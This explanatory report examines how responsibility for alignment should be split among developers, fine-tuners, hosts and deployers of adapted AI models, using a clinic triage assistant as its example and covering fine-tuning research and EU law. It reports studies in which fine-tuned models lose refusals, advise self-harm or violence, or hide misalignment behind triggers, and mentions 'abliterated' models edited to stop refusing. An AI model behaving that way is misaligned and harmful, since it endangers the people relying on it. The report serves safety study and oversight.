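# Who should be responsible for alignment when many people adapt frontier AI models

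## Who adapts frontier models, and what can each party see and change?

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. The most capable ones are called frontier models, and only a few companies have the money and computing power to train them. Adapting one costs far less, and thousands of firms and individuals do it, most of whom are not safety specialists. They either train the model further on their own data or build it into a product without changing the model itself.

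The company that trained the model has normally worked on its alignment, meaning the degree to which it behaves as its developers and users intend, including refusing harmful requests and not deceiving people. Adaptation can undo part of that work, sometimes without the adapter noticing. Responsibility for keeping an adapted model safe could fall to the company that trained it, the people who changed it, or the organisation that deployed it. Where it should fall depends a good deal on what each of them can see and do, because a duty to prevent a problem achieves little if whoever holds it can neither detect nor stop the problem.

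### From the laboratory to the clinic's telephone

Suppose a clinic hires a three-person firm that mostly writes booking software to build an assistant for its phone lines. The assistant answers calls, asks about symptoms, and sorts callers by whether they need an ambulance now, an appointment today, or an appointment later in the week. The firm builds it by adapting an existing foundation model. None of the three has ever trained a model from scratch or tested one for safety.

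The company that trained that model is the upstream developer. Between it and the contractor there is often a host, which may be Hugging Face, the largest public library of downloadable models, or a cloud service like Amazon Bedrock that runs models for its customers. The contractor is the adapter. It may be a fine-tuner, which trains the model further, an integrator, which builds a product around the model without altering it, or both. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work. The caller is at the end of the chain and may not know the others exist. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add suppliers of data and computing power at the top of the chain and app stores near the bottom. They also point out that one company can hold several of these positions, as OpenAI does by training the GPT models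 and running a store for applications based on them.

Fine-tuning is the deepest change the contractor can make, because it alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and produce the model's behaviour. The contractor might take four thousand old call transcripts, pair each with the decision a nurse made, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights slightly until the model's answers resemble the nurse's. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what else has changed in the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite research that put the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1% of the cost of the original training.

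An integrator can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation, such as to ask the caller's age first, never suggest a dose, and transfer anyone with chest pain. With retrieval, the software searches a store of documents, here the clinic's own protocols, and adds the relevant passages to the text the model works from. Tool use lets the model issue commands that other software carries out, such as checking the diary or booking a slot. The contractor can reverse any of these changes in minutes by deleting a line or disconnecting a tool. They can still cause harm, because a good model will give bad advice if a protocol in the document store is out of date.

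### Where the weights sit

How much anyone can observe or repair depends mostly on whose computers hold the weights. With API access, the model stays on its owner's servers. The contractor's software sends text over the internet and receives text back, and the owner can monitor, restrict or withdraw the service. With open weights, the upstream developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and from then on it cannot see or stop what people do with them. The contractor might choose an API to avoid running expensive hardware, or open weights to keep recordings of patients on site.

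| Party | Under API access | Under open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Can see training files, prompts and replies, within its privacy terms. Can filter requests, replace the model or close the account. | Sees download counts at most. Can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies or make anyone switch. |
| Host | A cloud host runs the model and can cut off the traffic. | Sees uploads, descriptions and downloads. Can delete a listing, but not the copies people have already taken. |
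| Contractor as fine-tuner | Chooses the training data and tests the result, without seeing the weights. Can return to the original model for as long as the owner offers it. | Holds the weights, can alter them by any method, and can keep the original for good. |
| Contractor as integrator | Controls prompts, documents and tools. The owner may update or retire the model underneath. | Has the same controls, over a model that stays fixed until the contractor replaces it. |
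| Clinic | Sees bookings and complaints, and learns what became of patients. Can switch the line off. | The same, and can also keep the whole system and its logs on its own machines. |
| Caller | Hears a voice. Can hang up or ask for a person. | The same. |

API access and open release differ most in who can fix a flaw after release. An upstream developer that finds a flaw in a model behind an API can repair it for every customer at once, although the repair may disrupt a product whose instructions the contractor had fitted to the old version. After an open release, each holder of a copy has to hear about the flaw and decide to act. However, Williams and colleagues argue that someone who holds the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of their own changes than someone who fine-tuned through an API. The contractor gains that ability with open weights, even if its three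 booking-software developers don't know how to use it.

Only the clinic sees the results of the assistant's advice. If the assistant tells a man to wait until Thursday and he has a heart attack on Tuesday, nobody upstream learns of it unless the clinic tells them. Williams and colleagues call the general pattern "distributed responsibility", in which each party controls a different part of the system and has only partial knowledge of the rest.

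### How many adapters there are, and what they write down

Nobody has a full count of the people who adapt models. The best-documented group is on Hugging Face, where Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gathered the records of 1.86 million models and linked each to the parent its maker had declared. One modest family tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and holds 146 derivatives over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantizations, compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen have children of their own. Other lineages run to nearly 40 generations. A contractor who searches the site for a medical model could easily end up with one that has been revised five or ten times by people who have never met.

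The collection has grown since that census, reaching 2.96 million public models by August 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). It had passed three million by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the platform's autumn report. Derivatives account for a large part of this growth. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes the platform's finding that people were adding 180 to 210 derivatives of Alibaba's open Qwen models every day.

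The totals are less precise than they look and are best read as orders of magnitude. Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. The autumn figure was over 170,000. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own August figure of more than 300,000.

The AI Wire also reported that 85.6% of these models have never reached 200 downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories draw 99.2% of the traffic. Inspecting that 1.5%, about 44,000 repositories, would be far more manageable than inspecting all three million. But download counts are a poor guide to consequences, since the contractor's copy would count as a single download no matter how many patients call the clinic.

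The balance among adapters has shifted away from large companies. According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage the big companies' models for everyone else. Some do not intend to preserve the original safeguards. In late 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included at least three derivatives with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names (abliteration means editing the weights to remove a model's tendency to refuse). Two of them had more than 1.7 million downloads each.

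What a contractor knows about a model before using it comes mainly from the model card, the page on which a maker describes a model's uses, performance and risks. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, with a median length of about 238 words. The models without cards are mostly outside any family tree, and nearly every model within a tree has some sort of card. The greater concern is that cards get shorter as models are adapted and undocumented decisions accumulate. A parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

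Safety information is the part of a model card most likely to be missing. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a study by Mamirov and colleagues, who scored 100 cards against the documentation list in the EU's AI Act and found that the technical details were usually present and the safety information was largely missing. An older study by Pepe and colleagues of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 18% reported anything about bias and 14% disclosed their training datasets. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a comparison in which the thousand most-downloaded models had better cards than the thousand least-downloaded. But Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

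A licence is one of the few ways an upstream developer can bind people it will never meet, but its conditions can also be lost as models are adapted. Across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed about 15% of the time, mostly from company licences with conditions to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. When a Gemma derivative changes licence, it most often moves to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. If each generation had an independent 15% chance of a licence change, fewer than half of the models five generations down would still have the original licence. This estimate is rough because real changes cluster.

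Laufer and colleagues suspect that the desire for openness outweighs any fear of enforcement. Carelessness would explain some of it just as well, since a hobbyist filling in a form may type the name of the licence they know. In either case, the contractor who reads "MIT" on the page isn't told that somebody upstream had set conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 93.4% of the 6,664 models it checked had no licence file. Of the 28,516 applications it checked further down the chain, where the integrators are, 66.5% had no README, the file in which a developer explains what the software is.

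All of this depends on what people chose to declare. In the same audit, only 29.6% of 1.92 million models named a base model. The rest must include many original models, but also undeclared derivatives. Investigators who have the weights can recover some of the missing links. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of related models with a third member of the same family. Seen from the parent, the changes that produced two different children point in nearly unrelated directions, whereas seen from one child, the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction. Using this asymmetry, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of cases, across 176 language models from 16 families. The test can establish which model came first, but not what data the fine-tuner used or which clinic is running the fine-tuned model.

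Hugging Face's figures don't include private fine-tunes or products that run through an API, as the platform itself notes. Few public numbers cover these. Williams and colleagues cite Microsoft's customer count for its Azure OpenAI service, which grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. That count is three years old and measures customers, not adapted models. If the clinic's contractor used an API, no public dataset would include the adaptation. The model's owner would have a record of it, but would probably see one small account among a great many.

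### The problem of many hands

In the case of the man who had the heart attack, every party's account may be true, but that does not help him. The upstream developer never tested its model for telephone triage. An intermediary compressed the model and made no promises. The contractor trained it on transcripts that the clinic supplied, and the clinic relied on the contractor because nobody on its staff could judge the work.

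The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued for judging people individually, because blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known or controlled, and blaming the whole organisation lets each individual off. His test was whether a person's acts or omissions contributed to the result and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance does not excuse someone who ought to have found out. That makes it hard for the contractor to plead ignorance, since it could have tested the assistant on a hundred invented emergencies before connecting it to the telephone.

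Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the argument to computing in 1996. Teams write software and assemble it from modules that other teams wrote earlier for other purposes, so a fault can arise from a combination that no single author examined. Adapted models fit this description closely, but they are harder to inspect, because a fine-tuner cannot read a model's weights the way a programmer can read a module. Williams and colleagues, writing in 2025, found verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream changes "surprisingly scarce" and suggested that the difficulty of proving a causal link might be one reason. Another possible reason is that little harm had occurred.

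People often use the word "responsibility" for three different duties, two of which, accountability and liability to compensate, Nissenbaum insisted on keeping separate. The first is a duty to act beforehand, such as by testing the assistant on emergencies, restricting what it may say, or declining to sell it. This duty makes sense only for someone who can still change something, so who has it depends on the access arrangements in the table above. The second is a duty to explain, which means keeping records and being able to account afterwards for what one did and why. A fine-tuner who kept no copy of the training data cannot meet it. The third is a duty to pay the person who was harmed. The money can come from someone who did nothing wrong and knows nothing about the system, as it does when an insurer settles a claim.

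The three can fall on different parties. In the clinic's case, the contractor is best placed to explain the fine-tuning but is probably the least able to pay compensation for a heart attack. The upstream developer could easily pay, but if it released the weights openly, it may never have heard of the clinic.

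## Does a model's alignment survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Alignment often survives ordinary fine-tuning only in part. In published experiments with harmless training data, the results range from no measurable damage to a rise in unsafe answers from 0% to 85.7% on a test of harmful requests. The outcome depends on the training data, the training method and how long training lasts. The clinic's contractor is a typical case. It wants a model that sorts callers as a nurse would, and its four thousand call transcripts contain nothing malicious, so it has no particular reason to check how the finished assistant responds to someone asking for a lethal dose.

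### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public datasets of everyday instructions and helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Both models became less safe, but the decline was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful examples. The models might have forgotten some of their safety training while learning something new, or training only on helpful answers might have upset a balance between helping and refusing.

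Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada later tested how repeatable the effect was. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), they fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of Alpaca and Dolly that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In every combination, the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more of the 440 unsafe requests than the originals did, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

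Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions instead of the human-written ones. This did far less harm, so most of the damage seems to come from the unfamiliar content or style of the answers rather than from training itself. That is a problem for the contractor, because the nurses' decisions are useful as training data precisely where they differ from what the model would have said.

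In contrast, GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer unsafe requests after the Canadian team fine-tuned it through OpenAI's API. The training log showed that OpenAI had run a safety evaluation, and the team inferred that the company had built safeguards into the service. OpenAI's monitoring also detected the team's safety test but wrongly flagged the account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because some of the test questions asked for political persuasion.

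The training method also greatly affects how much safety a model loses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using just 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and the share of unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. It rose most for a copy of Llama with extra safety training, from 0% to 85.7%. They repeated the training with LoRA, a cheaper and very common method that trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After the same 100 examples, the ordinary Llama's rate was only 2.4%. After 5,000 examples it reached 44.8%, although Qwen's was only 9.1%. Training on a hundred examples uses far too little computing power to reach the threshold at which EU guidance treats a fine-tuner as a model provider.

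Figures as high as 75.4% are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Guo and colleagues trained on the examples five times, which also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. A contractor would probably notice such a large drop. The LoRA run with 5,000 examples is more worrying, because the MMLU score fell by only three points while nearly half the answers to harmful requests became unsafe.

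### Why refusals are so fragile

Fine-tuning seems to leave a model's ability to recognize harmful requests mostly intact but disrupt the step that turns recognition into refusal. Guo and colleagues looked at the signals for refusing and complying at each layer of a Llama model that had received extra safety training. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model as it began to answer the same request restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance.

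If a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, restoring its safety should take few examples, and it did. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers down to 0%, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making every reply begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate of unsafe answers in one version from 59.6% to 2.1%, though that opening would be unsuitable for a triage line. Guo and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion weights, and they note that larger ones may behave differently.

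Some training examples do much more damage than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a way to rank them before training. They first made a safer version and a harmful version of the model, which gave them two directions in which the weights could move. For each training example, they calculated the small change it would make to the weights and measured how far that change pointed in each direction. The example's risk score is

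risk = Σ [(update · harmful direction) − (update · safe direction)]

where each dot stands for the degree of alignment between the two changes, and the sum runs over all the parts of the model that training alters. An example with a high score pushes the model towards the harmful version even if its text looks innocent.

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, ordered from riskiest to safest. The rates of unsafe answers were 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the groups correctly for a Qwen model four times as large. The contractor could therefore score its transcripts on a small open model before paying to train a bigger one, although the published tests only transferred scores between open models.

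Guo and colleagues had less success with filtering. They fine-tuned a model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety according to two older ranking methods, and more than half of its answers were still unsafe. Differences in method may explain some of the gap between the two results. Wang and colleagues found that the same older methods ranked examples poorly. They also mostly used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues updated every weight. Filtering seems useful, but it can't replace testing the finished model.

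### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. In the training examples, users asked for help with code and received answers containing security holes that they had not requested and were not warned about. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the resulting model advised users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast and argued that humanity should be wiped out. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

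The headline rate of 20% came from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, and it would still be alarming in an assistant that takes hundreds of calls a day. Few people would set out to train a model on insecure code, but a company that fine-tunes on its own software archive might do so without realising it.

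Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code, trained matching copies on secure code, and compared how each pair completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them. The original finding held for GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both of the random seeds tried. Three more became misaligned with one seed. Larger models tended to become more severely misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

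In most of the affected runs, the model had learned its coding task before it became misaligned, so stopping early helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when it was still no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. Across the seven affected runs, the last safe version kept 93% of task performance on average. It kept at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

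To stop early, a fine-tuner needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Schreiber and Goldstein had none for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's service saved two earlier checkpoints, but these came after the third and fourth passes through the data. Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned during the first pass.

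Early stopping failed on the kind of data that matters most to the clinic. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No checkpoint kept 90% of task performance while avoiding misalignment. This is hardly surprising, since a model that has learned to give reckless advice has already learned to endanger people. If its transcripts include many bad decisions, the contractor needs to correct them before training.

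In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about early stopping. They fine-tuned models on several narrow datasets, including risky financial advice, and misalignment generally grew as the models got better at reproducing the training answers. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the answers equally well but behaved meaningfully better. The two papers are compatible if a model can master insecure coding well before it stops improving on the training answers, whereas learning to give bad advice is nearly the same as learning to misbehave.

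Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight open models and thirteen datasets, and found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility. They scored susceptibility from 0, meaning no change, to 1, the worst possible result, and scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Their largest model had 70 billion weights, while Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends heavily on models above 200 billion, so both findings may be right. For a contractor choosing among models of ordinary size, the number of weights is a poor guide to risk. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. If so, its near-perfect score may not hold under other training methods.

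More reassuringly, they found almost no increase in misbehaviour in comparison models trained on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, using LoRA and a single pass through the data. Light fine-tuning on good answers can evidently leave a model's alignment almost unchanged. However, none of these experiments involved fine-tuning the strongest models of late 2026. The largest models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

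### Measuring the change

A fine-tuned model's safety score is hard to interpret without the score of the model it came from. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions in a simulated hospital room. The Llama models violated medical ethics in 80.7% of cases on average, and Anthropic's Claude models in 13.5%. A 50% violation rate after fine-tuning could therefore mean that a Llama model became much safer or that a Claude model became much less safe.

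Domingues and colleagues express the change as a share of the room the original had to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 55% gives 0.5, because the model has gone half of the way from its starting point to the worst possible result. A negative number means that it improved. Applied to the figures from Guo and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula gives:

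| Version | Unsafe answers | Change in percentage points | Share of room to worsen | MMLU knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | – | – | 68.6 |
| 100 harmless examples, all weights | 75.4% | +69.2 | 0.74 | 55.0 |
| 100 harmless examples, LoRA | 2.4% | −3.8 | −0.04 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 harmless examples, LoRA | 44.8% | +38.6 | 0.41 | 65.3 |

This comparison shows the contractor whether its model got worse, but not why. Suppose the contractor updates all the weights using 100 transcripts, some of which contain poor nursing decisions, and the model then gives unsafe answers 80% of the time. Correcting those decisions might lower the rate by less than five points, because training on 100 harmless examples in the same way produced a rate of 75.4%. To separate the effect of the poor decisions from the effect of fine-tuning itself, whoever has to fix the model needs a matched control,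 a second model trained in the same way on the same prompts but with sound answers. The clinic doesn't need the control, because it only has to know that the product is unsafe.

The test should also measure ordinary competence, because a model that can no longer follow a question will fail safety tests for the wrong reason. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a comparison of 264 fine-tuned models, excluded ten that had stopped working properly and nineteen whose usefulness had collapsed. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that becomes more misaligned while losing over five points of capability. They also score eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, because an overall score can hide an increase in one of them. Averaged over their models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but it made discriminatory answers more common.

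Detecting small differences takes repeated runs. Results in the Canadian experiment differed by nine points between random seeds, so a contractor who trains once, tests once and sees a three-point improvement has learned very little.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

A fine-tuned model can pass a general safety test and still misbehave when a conversation resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

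Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide the problem in the same way. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. Models given further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour also looked aligned in standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt related to code.

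Real training data is usually mixed in this way. If a few hundred of the contractor's transcripts contain dangerous advice about chest pain, the model might pass a general test and go wrong only when someone calls about chest pain. The contractor can test for that because it knows what is in the transcripts, but someone who downloads the finished model without the data would have to guess what to test for.

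Tests can also miss a fault if they use the wrong kind of input. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small Gemma vision-language model on racially stereotyped descriptions of faces. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 100, it scored 41 on text questions and 71 on unrelated questions with pictures. Both figures use the worst of three answers to each question, so they overstate typical behaviour, but the gap persisted across every training setting. If the clinic later lets patients send photographs of a rash, the contractor should test with photographs.

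### What audits of medical models have found

Most of these experiments use data that researchers made or selected for the purpose. Evidence on models built for real use comes mainly from medicine, and comparable before-and-after audits in law and finance are hard to find. Nakao and Takemoto compared fourteen medical models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Seven had become safer, and the average violation rate fell by 3.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models became less safe. The small version of Google's MedGemma also became less safe, but the large version became safer.

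In other tests, medical fine-tunes scored worse on safety than the models they came from. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models in Japanese over several turns of conversation, compared two II-Medical models with their Qwen3 originals. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. One test used 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, and the fine-tuned model gave biased judgments in 13 pairs, against 6 for the original. With only 40 pairs, the difference on this one measure could be due to chance.

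Both unfavourable comparisons involve derivatives of Qwen3, while Nakao and Takemoto covered several model families and a different task. On this evidence, a medical label is almost no guide to whether a model is safer or less safe than its parent. Even deliberate safety training may bring only a modest gain. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports that a medical model trained specifically for safety and ethics showed about 3–5% less unsafe behaviour than the original model under adversarial testing.

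### Changing the product without changing the weights

An integrator does not change the model's weights, so it cannot damage alignment as a fine-tuner can. It can still put the model in a role for which the original safety training was inadequate. Nakao and Takemoto gave each model a system prompt describing a hospital robot, its eleven skills and the layout of a patient's room, followed by 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. The average violation rate was 54.4%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, though newer and larger open-weight models did better. Models refused obviously destructive orders more readily than plausible-sounding orders to delay an emergency response, and complying with an order to delay is the kind of error a triage line most needs to avoid.

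Nakao and Takemoto did not test the models on the same instructions outside the robot role, so their figures cannot show how much of the problem the role caused. The figures do show that an integrator should test the model in the job it will do. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly only cut the average violation rate among the 17 worst models from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also raised the small MedGemma model's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, which an integrator who tested only harmful instructions would have missed.

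Text in a prompt can also misalign a model without any fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt produced broad misalignment in 2–17% of answers. Examples of insecure code had no such effect. An integrator can remove the examples in minutes, but only if it suspects they are causing the problem.

### Who could have caught each failure?

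A safety test applies only to the version of the model that someone tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a model that passed its tests can give rise to many derivatives that would fail. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a related supply-chain risk, in which organisations reuse public fine-tunes without repeating the original safety training. The upstream developer appears below only as an API owner, because it cannot detect or undo changes to weights it has released.

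The dollar figures are what Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI in 2025 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on about 14,600 examples. The time to review transcripts is a rough estimate that assumes two minutes per transcript.

| Failure | Who could detect it | Who could prevent it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data weakens refusals | The contractor or API owner, by giving the same unsafe requests to both versions | The contractor, with gentler training or added safety examples; the API owner, through safeguards in its service | A few hundred test requests per version, and perhaps 10–50 safety examples. A repeat training job cost $17–38. |
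| Insecure code causes broad misalignment | Anyone who can test checkpoints, meaning the contractor with open weights or the API owner | The contractor, by stopping early, lowering the learning rate or cleaning the code | About 7% of task performance on average when stopping early, plus a control run |
| Transcripts teach dangerous medical advice | The clinic, whose nurses can recognise bad decisions | The clinic and contractor together, by correcting the transcripts before training | About 130 hours of nurses' time for 4,000 transcripts |
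| Misalignment appears only on certain topics or in certain formats | The contractor, or an API owner that examines the training files | The contractor, by removing the bad examples, since later safety training may only hide the fault | Tests written for each product, which may still miss a trigger |
| The contractor inherits a fault from an earlier fine-tuner | The earlier fine-tuner, the host or the contractor, by comparing the model with its original | The earlier fine-tuner, by repairing it; the contractor, by choosing another model | One before-and-after test per model, and much more work if the model card names no original |
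| An unaltered model fails in a new role | The integrator, in simulated calls; the clinic, from what happens to patients | The integrator, by choosing a safer model or limiting what it can do | Two sets of tests, one harmful and one harmless, and possibly a more expensive model |

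## What does the law now require of those who adapt a model?

In December 2026, a firm that fine-tunes a model in the EU has almost no legal duties for what it does to the model itself. If it turns the model into a product for a sensitive purpose, such as sorting patients or job applicants, it will have heavy duties, but these start only in December 2027 or August 2028. American state laws on frontier models mostly concern the companies that train them. China comes closest to checking whether an adapted model still refuses the requests it should.

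### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product somebody builds around it. The provider of either is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The clinic would normally be the deployer.

Since August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, its term for foundation models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are generally exempt from the first two duties. The Act requires safety work only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes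 any model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

Below that level, the rules for models do not require anyone to make a model refuse anything, so a fine-tuner who weakens a small open model's refusals is removing something those rules never required.

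For systems, the duties depend on the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses that include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. Annex III of the Act also includes emergency patient triage, which fits the clinic's telephone line well. The assistant may also be a medical device, in which case the EU's older device rules already apply. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, document the system, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and robust. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements. Providers do this themselves for most uses on the list, but many medical devices need assessment by an outside body.

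The clinic, as deployer, will have to follow the contractor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and report serious incidents to the contractor and the authorities. For example, if the assistant tells a man with heart trouble to wait until Thursday, the contractor should at least hear about it.

However, if the clinic commissions the assistant and runs it under its own name, the clinic may be the provider and the contractor only its supplier. The two would be wise to agree in their contract which of them is the provider, because the clinic may not realise that putting its name on the assistant could make it responsible for the conformity assessment.

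### When an integrator becomes the provider

Under the current text of Article 25 (European Commission, *Article 25*), someone who changes a system already on the market becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on one, modify one substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The rule on changing a system's purpose is the one most likely to apply to integrators. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose system and uses it through an API to rank job applicants. The company only writes a prompt template and doesn't change the model, yet it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. An integrator who writes a page of instructions can therefore have far heavier duties than a fine-tuner who alters every weight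 in a model and publishes the result. This makes sense if the danger comes from how a model is used, and an unaltered model can fail in a new role. But the rule doesn't cover an intermediary who publishes a badly damaged model for others to build on.

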